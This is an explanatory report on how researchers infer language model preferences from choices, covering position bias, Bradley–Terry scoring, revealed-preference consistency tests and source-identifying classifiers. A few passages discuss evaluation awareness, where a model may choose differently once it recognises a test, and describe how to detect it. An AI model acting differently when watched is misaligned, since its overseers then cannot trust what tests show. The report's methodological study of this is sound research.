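# Measuring what language models prefer: choices as evidence, apart from writing style

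## Preference, style and choice in language models

Research on language model preferences studies what systems such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to choose when they have more than one option: which of two tasks to do, which outcome to favour, which tool to use, or whose interests to serve in an answer. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from economics and psychology, where scholars have argued since the 1930s over what an observer may infer from a choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for this research. A model that favours some tasks may steer conversations towards them or work less hard on others, and its preferences may conflict with the user's. The paper also cites AI welfare as a reason, but researchers can measure preferences without first settling that debate. "Preference" here means a stable disposition to choose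 one thing over another, and does not imply consciousness or feeling.

### How a model comes to choose

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The draw is random, so the same prompt can end in "A" on one run and "B" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities exactly. Lower values shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. The claim that a model "chooses A" is therefore a claim about how often it answers "A", and a single answer is weak evidence for it.

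A language model becomes an agent when software acts on the text it writes. The model writes a command or a search query, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often for many steps. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues supplied a command line, a web search, a page reader and a way to end the session, with a limit of ten turns. An agent's choices include what it looks up and when it stops, as well as any option it names.

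Developers train most public models to answer as a helpful assistant. This is the model's default persona, but a prompt can set a different one. A choice is therefore evidence first of all about the persona that produced it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tell the model in one prompt that it is Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000 a year, and ask which of two women he likes. The model's answer is at least partly a guess about Peter. Nottingham, a researcher working on the same problem, objects to this prompt in a blog post for much the same reason.

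Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a different problem. A model that has learned what testers like may choose differently in a test than in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues think their experiments suffer less from this than most, partly because few of their questions have an obvious "right" answer. That seems fair when both options are temperature conversions, but it is less reassuring when one option is plainly more harmful than the other.

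### Style and selection

Suppose two models are asked where to donate. If both answer in the same friendly tone, but one recommends a malaria charity and the other an animal shelter, they differ in selection, and the money ends up in different places. If both recommend the malaria charity, one in a single dry line and the other in three cheerful paragraphs, they differ only in style.

Style covers the features of the wording (vocabulary, tone, length, format) that can change without changing what is selected. Selection is the option, outcome or action that the output brings about, however the model words it. Some features, such as length, can belong to either. If two models answer the same question and one rambles, the difference in length is style. But when a model picks a list of five words to sort over a list of ten, length is part of the selection because the options differ in the amount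 of work.

A home-made test with two halves does most of the sorting in what follows:

- Vary the wording and see whether the selection holds. Rephrase the question, ask for one word and then for a page, ask for a formal answer and then a chatty one. If the malaria charity survives all of that, the recommendation does not hang on the phrasing.
- Hold the wording and see whether the selection moves. Require every model to reply with a single letter, so that tone and length have nowhere to go. If the models still name different charities, style cannot explain the difference.

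Models that write similarly can still make different choices. Wang and colleagues found that models wrote rather similar essays when free to write anything, but did different things once they had tools. The essays alone would have made the models seem more alike than they were.

### Stated, hypothetical and revealed

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. Economists once held that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more pleasure. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists largely did not adopt his definition, but they kept the method under the name of revealed preference. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y if the chooser takes X from some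 set of options that also contains Y.

Evidence about a language model's preferences can usefully be divided into three kinds, which a sorting task can illustrate. If a model is asked whether it minds sorting long lists of words, its reply is a stated preference and has no consequences. If it is told about a list of 80 words and a list of 160 and asked only which it would rather sort, its answer is a hypothetical choice. If it is shown the two lists and must write the letter of its choice on the first line and the sorted words underneath, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, its answer is evidence of a revealed preference, because the model has to act on it. A preference can also be revealed without anyone presenting a choice, through the effect of the model's outputs, such as advice that changes depending on which company stands to gain.

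Authors use these terms inconsistently, especially "revealed". Gu and colleagues call it a stated preference when a model answers whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a revealed preference when the model decides whether an imaginary self-driving car should swerve into one pedestrian to spare five others. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is just as hypothetical as the first, since the model has no reason to think that it faces the decision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also uses "revealed" for choices in about 3,000 described dilemmas. Nottingham lists three routes to revealed preferences: games and similar environments in which the model acts, logs of real conversations, and realistic scenarios. The papers she goes on to review all use scenarios. Wang and colleagues, however, classify the comparisons between described outcomes in *Utility Engineering*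 (Mazeika and others, 2025) as "stated", while this report calls them hypothetical choices.

The looser usage has some merit, because a dilemma and a real request both reach the model as text. A well-built scenario may be hard to distinguish from a real request, though a two-line puzzle about pedestrians is easy to recognize as hypothetical. For any given experiment, checking what happened after the model answered is more informative than relying on the label in the title.

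Wang and colleagues defend their use of "revealed" by analogy with experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to pick honestly. The model's stake is the task itself, not money. Choices alone don't settle whether sorting 160 words is any burden to a model.

### Turning pairs into scores

Most experiments use forced choice, in which the prompt offers two options and the model must name one. *Mind the Gap* compares this with a format that also allows "equal preference" and "depends". Under forced choice, a model with no preference must still pick an option, and the option's position in the prompt often determines which one it picks. This is position bias, a tendency to pick the option in a given place (first, or labelled A) whatever it contains.

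Samuelson's approach in its simplest form does not cope well with any of this. A model that picks X 95 times in 100 has also picked Y five times, so each counts as at least as good as the other and the model comes out as indifferent. Researchers therefore work with frequencies, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into one score per option. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ is

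$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

where $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the scores. An equivalent and handier form uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are simply $\beta_i - \beta_j$. Fitted scores of this kind are what the literature calls utilities: the differences between them predict how often one option wins, and nothing in the method requires them to measure satisfaction.

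Position enters as one more term. Statisticians of sport met the same problem in home advantage, and in chess, where White moves first. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces the standard remedy to Davidson and Beaver in 1977, who added a constant for the favoured side. For a prompt with two options this gives

$$\ln \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \alpha s$$

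with $s = +1$ when $i$ comes first and $s = -1$ when it comes second. A positive $\alpha$ means that the model favours the first place, a negative one that it favours the second.

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so many papers convert them to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of pairings, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 600 points 97%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

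**A worked example.** A model chooses between X and Y many times. It picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 30% of the time when X comes second. The log-odds are $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. Writing $d$ for the preference term $\beta_X - \beta_Y$, the model gives two equations:

$$d + \alpha = 2.20, \qquad d - \alpha = -0.85$$

Half the sum gives $d = 0.675$, and half the difference gives $\alpha = 1.52$. Without the position effect, the model would choose X about 66% of the time, a lead of 117 Elo points. The position term is 264 points, more than twice as large, and would make the model choose the first of two equally attractive options about 82% of the time.

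An experimenter who always printed X first would have reported a lead of 382 points, most of it an artefact of the order. Shuffling the order and averaging gives 60%, which is much closer to the truth but still too near 50%, because a strong position bias outweighs the preference in both orders. Wang and colleagues therefore randomise the order and also fit $\alpha$, which was above 400 points for several of their models.

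Other researchers handle the same problem differently. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which deals with language models as judges, notes that the probability of $i$ winning from first place and the probability of $j$ winning from first place should sum to 1 but often do not. In the example they are 0.9 and 0.7, which sum to 1.6. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, is stricter. It shows each pair in both orders, counts a win only if the same side wins both times, and lists the remaining pairs separately as "order-sensitive". If the majority in each order counts as the verdict, the example fails that test, since X usually wins from first place and usually loses from second. So the same data yield a mild preference for X under the fitted version and no verdict under the strict one. The fitted version keeps more information but, unlike the strict one, assumes that position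 adds the same amount to every pair. That assumption is doubtful if, say, order affects the model's choices more when the descriptions are long.

Two further cautions apply to any score of this kind.

First, a score measures how reliably one option wins, not how much is at stake. If a model answers with a bare letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the 0.675 above becomes 1.35 and X wins 79% of the time instead of 66%, even though the model hasn't changed. At temperature 0, ignoring position effects, X would win every time. Scores from experiments at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable (Wang and colleagues ran everything at temperature 1).

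Second, when one option wins every comparison, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *What Proves You Wrong* therefore reports ranks and uses the size of the gaps only as a diagnostic. Wang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, which keeps them finite, but the largest scores then partly reflect the penalty.

### Transitivity and cycles

Giving each option a single score assumes that the model's choices are transitive, meaning that if it picks proofreading over translation and translation over summarising, it also picks proofreading over summarising. A violation of transitivity is a cycle, in which the model picks proofreading over translation, translation over summarising, and summarising over proofreading. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, because proofreading would need a score both higher and lower than summarising.

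The Bradley–Terry model returns scores even when choices form a cycle. If each of three options beats the next 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pairing, as though the language model had no preferences. Because the scores don't show whether choices are consistent, researchers have to count cycles separately. Wang and colleagues calculate the share of three-option sets that form a cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. A language model that always picks the first option also scores 25% when the order is random, so position bias can look like incoherence on this measure.

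Philosophers and economists care about preference cycles because of the money pump argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. She starts with A, trades it for C, then for B, then for A again, and has lost thirty cents. A dealer could repeat this forever. The argument assumes she keeps paying at every step, which people might not do in practice, but Wang and colleagues regard such exploitation as a security risk for AI agents with inconsistent preferences.

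Transitive preferences can also produce cycles in observed choices if they change over time. The psychology paper *Transitivity of preferences* re-examined Amos Tversky's classic 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found many of the results consistent with choosers whose order of preference is transitive at any one moment but changes over time. Suppose a chooser ranks the three tasks as proofreading, translation, summarising on a third of occasions; as translation, summarising, proofreading on another third; and as summarising, proofreading, translation on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, yet in the pooled data proofreading beats translation, translation beats summarising, and summarising beats proofreading, each two times in three. A language model whose persona changes between runs could produce the same pattern, so it is worth checking whether the persona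 stayed fixed before concluding from a cycle that the model has no order of preference.

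## What choices can and cannot prove about desire

A chooser with stable preferences should at least avoid contradicting itself. Economists have shown that consistent choices always fit the pursuit of some goal, but that goal may have had no part in producing them.

### Two shopping baskets

Suppose a language model buys coffee and tea for an office on a budget of 12 dollars a week. In week 1, coffee costs 1 dollar a packet and tea costs 2 dollars. In week 2, the prices swap. The model spends the full 12 dollars each week, buying 2 packets of coffee and 5 of tea in week 1, then 5 of coffee and 2 of tea in week 2.

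If more coffee and more tea are always better, no ranking of baskets fits both purchases. In week 1 the model could have bought the second basket for 9 dollars, with money left for more, but it chose the first. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket for 9 dollars, but it chose the second.

The condition that the model has broken is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Write $x_t$ for the basket bought at prices $p_t$. If another basket $x_s$ cost no more at those prices, so that $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$, the purchase reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. Such comparisons can link into chains, and $x_t \, R \, x_s$ means that a chain leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. GARP is then

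$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

Under GARP, if the choices reveal a preference for one basket over another, the preferred basket must not have been cheaper when the chooser bought the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Samuelson's axiom of 1938 through Houthakker, who extended it to chains of choices in 1950, to Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) applies that theorem to language models. By the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is one continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget.

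If the purchases are instead 6 coffees and 3 teas in week 1, and 3 coffees and 6 teas in week 2, nothing conflicts, because each basket would have cost 15 dollars in the other week, which is over budget. A model that maximised the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas would buy exactly these baskets at these prices. So would a model that followed the rule "spend half the money on each", which never compares two baskets and would pass GARP at any prices. We can't tell from the receipts whether the model is maximising that utility function or following the rule.

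The choices also don't settle which utility function is right. With $c$ packets of coffee and $t$ of tea, the function $\min(c + 2t,\; 2c + t)$ fits both weeks too. The first function gives 12 packets of coffee and no tea a utility of zero, while this one rates them equal to the basket the model bought in week 1.

Real choosers make some inconsistent choices, so researchers usually report a score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the first example, the rejected basket cost 9 of the 12 dollars, so the contradiction disappears when the budget is cut to 75%, and the CCEI is 0.75. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

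In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in each, higher than that of human subjects. Andrews points out that these tests used two goods and relatively few budgets, so there were fewer chances for the model's choices to conflict than in a larger test. The scores barely moved when the researchers varied the randomness of the answers or put an age or gender in the prompt, but they depended on how the prompt worded the choice, which is more worrying for anyone looking for a preference that survives rewording.

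Developers could also train models directly to choose consistently. To do this, Andrews proposes a training penalty equal to 1 minus the CCEI, and says explicitly that the penalty does not determine what the model ends up pursuing. A model trained this way would pass a GARP test because its developer had rewarded consistency.

### A test of moral consistency

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the same test to ethics. In October 2024 he asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. One was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm, and another was that some risk to a few people is acceptable if it saves many lives. The models first answered without restriction, then went through 160 rounds in which they had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of five answers. The sets in each round obeyed a kind of budget,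 so moving one answer in a given direction meant giving up movement on another. The budgets changed from round to round, which makes GARP applicable.

A list of 100 sets may omit the one a consistent model would have chosen, so Seror did not require a perfect consistency score (CCEI). He compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated datasets of random choices from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random datasets, including Claude 3 Sonnet, a preview version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B. The highest CCEI was only 0.417, which Seror treats as a lower bound because of the missing options.

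If all 39 models had picked at random, about two would have passed. Seven passed, which is more than chance would normally produce, but it isn't obvious which of them passed by chance. The order of the results is also odd for a measure of moral coherence. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while Llama 3.1 405B, with roughly 400 times as many parameters, scored below 88% of its random datasets. Five models scored below at least 95% of their random datasets.

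Seror also fitted an ideal answer to each statement for the seven models that passed, and most were near the neutral 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B had answered 0 to everything in the unrestricted round, yet its fitted ideals range from 2.2 to 2.8. He suggests that the zeros may be self-censorship. A simpler possibility is that the lists are nearly symmetrical around 2.5, so random picking would probably produce ideals near neutral too.

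He concludes only that some models answer as if a utility function guided them. His method is "agnostic to the source of this coherence", which could be imitation of moral writing in the training data. He also leaves open whether the answers would carry over into advice or action. This caution seems right to methodologists and sceptics alike, because Afriat's theorem guarantees only that a utility function that fits the choices exists.

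### One behaviour, three explanations

Even perfectly consistent choices would leave it ambiguous what the chooser wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a chooser into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that more than one combination of planner and reward function always fits the behaviour.

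Take a model that always picks the shorter of two lists to sort. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for the short list | Reward for the long list | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take the short list, whatever the rewards |

On the first account, the model wants short lists and gets them. On the second, it wants to avoid them and always fails. On the third, it wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. More data won't help tell these accounts apart, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the chooser does in every situation.

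Choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the second and third, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The indifferent account contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an account can be. The anti-rational account only adds two minus signs to the rational one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't single out the intuitive account either. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the favoured account is the shortest, but that would be assuming the conclusion.

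Observation alone cannot break the tie, so some further assumption is needed. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some, since they routinely agree about what other people want. There are three candidate assumptions for the sorting model.

One assumption is that the chooser is competent, meaning it generally gets what it wants when doing so is trivial. Here the model only has to write one of two letters. If it also picks the long list when told to, it can turn a goal into the right letter. For the anti-rational account to be true, the model would have to do this correctly for goals in the prompt but choose the opposite of what it wants when acting on its own goals. This is logically possible but very implausible. The competence assumption is weaker when mistakes are systematic. An observer who allows only for random slips would mistake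 position bias for a preference for whatever comes first.

Inferring desire from choice is even less reliable when the chooser's beliefs are in doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with either desire, though they are opposites. Similarly, a model that preferred long lists but mistook the printed count for the number of words already sorted would pick the smaller number, just as a model that preferred short lists would.

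The second candidate, which is aimed at the indifferent account, is that if behaviour adapts when the means to an end change, it probably comes from a goal. If the model still finds the lighter task when the counts are missing, or when it must open a file to see them, the rule "it prints the letter next to the smaller number" no longer explains its choices. A longer rule always could, so varying the task in this way is good practice but doesn't prove that the model has a goal. The indifferent account should also be taken more seriously for a model than for a person, since a model could have learned such a rule from the many texts in which people choose less work.

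The last of the three is that the mechanism behind a choice matters, so researchers should examine it. If Alice's decision procedure computes her odds from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. This approach is the most promising, provided that the researcher has correctly identified what the internal quantities represent, which is difficult in a language model.

The three accounts predict the same choices, so which one is true matters little for predicting what an agent will select, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to treat a model well by giving it what it wants. If the anti-rational account is true, giving the model short lists would be exactly the wrong thing to do.

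### Whose desire is it?

Some philosophers deny that there is any further fact about desire behind the behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as interpretationists, who hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make rational sense given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour this treatment predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view rules out the anti-rational account, because it in effect makes a normative assumption, rationality, part of the definition of desire. On this view, the fixed rule also stops being a rival explanation if treating the model as wanting short lists predicts its behaviour well in all situations.

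Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that the view requires no particular internal state, intelligence or consciousness, only patterns in behaviour as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, describe a system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, but raise the objection that a language model's behaviour may be too disorganised to promote any. Perhaps the best answer comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2026), who writes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* of "quasi-desires", a term that leaves open whether they are desires in any deeper sense. He thinks that a core of consistency is enough to attribute many quasi-desires to a model, and that the model lacks them in domains where its behaviour is incoherent.

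Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this standard is too easy to meet, since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords to stock replies, would also have quasi-desires. An interpretationist can answer that a desire is worth attributing only when it predicts more than a short description of the mechanism would, and ELIZA's script is enough to predict its replies. But then one sorting experiment doesn't establish a desire either, because the rule "picks the shorter list" predicts the result just as well. Attributing a desire requires consistent choices across many kinds of task.

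The main alternative is to attribute the choices to a character the model plays. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, so that people can keep using everyday psychological words without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. "The assistant prefers short lists" would then be true in the way that "Hamlet hesitates" is true. The best argument for this view is that the same model can play both a miser and a philanthropist, and it is hard to see why either character's tastes should count as the model's own.

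Interpretationists can accept the observation and attribute the desire to something other than the model. Chalmers holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. On this view, two conversations with different characters involve two agents, each with its own quasi-desires. A defender of role play will reply that such an agent comes and goes with a prompt, so its tastes are little evidence of "what the model wants". Much of the remaining dispute is about which entity the desires belong to.

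The two sides can agree to test consistency within one fixed role, and to test separately whether a preference persists when the role changes. Andrews recommends the fixed role, citing a 2025 finding by Wen that giving models specialist personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced their GARP compliance.

Neither view gives a causal explanation. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for people who hold that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. Consistent choices are not enough to support that claim, for the same reason that the coffee and tea receipts were not enough to tell a maximiser from a shopper who splits the money in half.

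### Rival explanations and their tests

Researchers can use experiments to answer the narrower question of whether a model's disposition concerns what they think it does. A model that keeps picking the shorter list, for example, may be responding to something other than its length. The tests below do not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, but each can rule out a more ordinary mistake.

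- Answering habit. Several of Seror's models chose "Option 1" in every restricted round, and a note from one Mistral model described its pick as random. Swapping the order, the usual check for position bias, exposes a habit tied to a place, and changing the labels exposes one tied to a label.

- A guess at what the user wants. The same Mistral model explained another answer by assuming that the user shared its values. The test is a set of counterfactual prompts, identical except for one detail, in this case what the user stands to gain. If the model switches to the long list as soon as the user needs that one sorted, it was trying to be useful. That may well be a stable disposition, but it isn't a preference for short lists.

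- An assigned role. The researcher repeats the choice with no role in the prompt and then with several different ones. A choice that reverses when a lazy clerk becomes an eager apprentice belongs to the clerk. With no role in the prompt, the choice still belongs to the default assistant persona.

- A correlated feature. A short list has a smaller number printed beside it, takes fewer tokens to sort and offers fewer chances of error. To separate these, the options have to pull them apart: 160 words already in alphabetical order against 80 scrambled ones, for example, or two lists of equal length with one made of much longer words. With enough such pairs, the researcher can estimate the weight of each feature separately.

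- Unequal competence. The model may sort 80 words correctly and lose track at 160. It may then choose the short list because it can do the job, or take on the long one and fail in a way that looks like reluctance. As Armstrong and Mindermann remark about people, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that anyone wanted the failure. The remedy is to assign both lists without a choice, measure accuracy, and then offer choices only between tasks that the model does equally well. A strong choice between equally manageable tasks needs another explanation.

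- Evaluation awareness. The researcher presents the same choice once as an obvious experiment and once inside what looks like ordinary office work, then compares the rates. A large gap means that the experiment was measuring conduct under observation. A small gap is reassuring only if the office version was convincing, and a model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test.

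## Recognising a model by its text and its unprompted output

Software can identify with high accuracy which language model wrote a text. Researchers call a model's identifying features its fingerprint. Most of a fingerprint is style, so it is limited evidence of the model's tastes. Studies that come closer to measuring what a model chooses to write either restrict its options or let it write anything.

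### Training a classifier to name the source

Researchers send the same prompts to several models and label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. They train a classifier on most of the answers to predict which model wrote a given text, then test it on the rest. With five models, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so higher accuracy means the texts differ in some way the classifier can use.

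Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing, and the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

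To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| The same words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Layout only (bold, headings, lists), all other text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% |
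| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice matters a lot, since shuffling the words destroys every sentence but lowers accuracy by only about eight points. GPT-4o often writes "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often writes "according to" and "based on". Models also remain recognisable when prompts restrict the length or format of their answers. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% without such restrictions, 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to 100 words and 91.4% when it required plain text.

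GPT-4o mini rewrote all the texts, so the wording was largely its own, yet the new classifiers could still identify the original source. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' texts also differ in meaning, but Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, attribute the classifiers' success mostly to surface style. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the points, their order and the amount of detail, so the 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases doesn't settle which explanation is right. The summaries are more informative, because a single paragraph leaves much less room for differences in length and layout. Accuracy on them was still 58.1%, nearly three times the chance rate, which suggests that the answers differ somewhat in content.

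Content can include a choice, such as which of two treatments the model recommends, but it also includes whether the model adds a paragraph of background. A researcher could separate the two by extracting only the recommended option from each answer and training a classifier on those options. Sun and colleagues used general prompts, many of which have no option to extract.

### Why high accuracy is no evidence of preference

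Suppose two models always recommend the same charity but differ in ten small habits of phrasing. Each habit appears in 60% of the first model's answers and 10% of the second's, independently of the others. A classifier that uses one habit can be right at most 75% of the time. A classifier that uses all ten, and names the first model whenever at least four appear, is right about 97% of the time, even though the two models make identical choices.

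Two models can also be hard to tell apart even when their choices differ substantially. Suppose both answer with a single letter, and one picks the malaria charity 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. No classifier can identify the model from a single answer correctly more than 60% of the time. But if a million people asked each model and gave ten dollars as advised, the malaria charity would receive two million dollars more from the first group. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much two models' choices differ.

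Models can also be identified by their text when there is little reason to expect their tastes to differ. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) gave six public models the first 50 characters of web pages to continue, and a classifier identified the source with 85.0% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. They then trained their own models from scratch, removing one difference at a time. Accuracy was 55.6% for three models of different sizes trained on the same data, against 33.3% for guessing. It was 46.1% for three models of the same size that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data. Those three models performed about equally well on common-sense tests.

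A classifier that only counted words reached 44.5% accuracy on those three models, nearly as high as the one that read whole texts. Suzuki and colleagues therefore think the differences lie mostly in word frequencies and are unlikely to matter much in practice. In longer training runs, the models also became harder to tell apart as they saw more of the same data. A random seed could still change a model's preferences as well, but a classifier's success at telling models apart by counting words is not evidence that it does.

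Random seeds explain only a small part of the 97.1% accuracy for commercial models, and training text seems to matter much more. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model can evidently pick up another model's recognisable traits by training on its text. A source classifier can't be used to test whether it also picks up the other model's choices.

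### Ratings without wording

Requiring a model to answer with a single number removes vocabulary, tone and layout. Kriegmair and Wulff asked ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how funny, concrete, exciting or morally relevant a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1, giving about 75 million ratings.

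A difference in ratings can still be a mere habit. Some models, like some people, give high numbers to everything. Take four models that rate two words for humour from 1 to 5, with invented numbers:

| Model | "Wombat" | "Invoice" | Compared with model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | |
| B | 5 | 3 | One point higher on both words |
| C | 2 | 4 | Same average, opposite judgement |
| D | 5 | 1 | Same order, wider spread |

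Model B differs from A only in response habit, and model C differs in its judgement of particular words. To separate the two, Kriegmair and Wulff write the rating that model $j$ gives word $i$ on repetition $k$ as

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is what all the models agree on about the word, $\beta_j$ is the model's habit of rating high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is its judgement of this particular word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is variation between repetitions. The method then estimates how much of the total variance comes from each term.

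Agreement between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and item-specific judgement for 16.9%. Response habit and variation between repetitions together made up the remaining 51%. The item-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it sounds masculine or feminine. Simulated data with no item-specific judgement never produced a share above 0.033%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Response habit was substantial on the morality scale, so a model's high average there may simply reflect a habit of giving high numbers.

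Model D agrees with A about which word is funnier but uses more of the scale, which is also a response habit. Because $\beta_j$ can only move all of a model's ratings up or down together, the equation counts D's wider spread as item-specific judgement. Some of the 16.9% may therefore reflect habit rather than judgement.

In a second test, Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's item-specific deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then repeated this using other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much as other models' did. If models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings around a shared order, both should predict about equally well. So at least part of the item-specific share looks like real disagreement about words.

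Differences in how models rate words are not preferences, because a model that rates "invoice" as unfunny has not chosen or rejected anything. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict what a model does.

### When a model does the scoring

Full answers to realistic questions give more information than ratings, but someone has to read them. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 prompts to 18 models. Ten prompts test ability, with tasks such as reasoning about a universe with different gravity or tracing the effects of a tariff. Others test whether a model goes along with a false premise, answers two versions of a question consistently or presents both sides of a policy fairly. Another set covers communication style, which Pei and colleagues convert into a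 four-letter personality type.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored every answer against a scoring guide and gave a justification for each score. It was also one of the 18 models being scored, as was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the experiment's design, the analysis and the drafting of the paper under human guidance. On resistance to false premises, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.00 and Grok-4 scored 0.25. Llama 3.1 405B also scored 1.00, so the judge wasn't the only model to receive the top score, but using a judge from another developer would have been an easy way to check the results.

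The gap between 1.00 and 0.25 also rests on only two prompts that test false premises. One asks for help with a drone flight over a flat Earth, and the other describes the Eiffel Tower as a watchtower from the Franco-Prussian War. Each is worth at most two points, so a score of 0.25 is one point out of four. Pei and colleagues take the spread as strong evidence that developers deliberately made different choices in training. That explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess because they compared only finished models.

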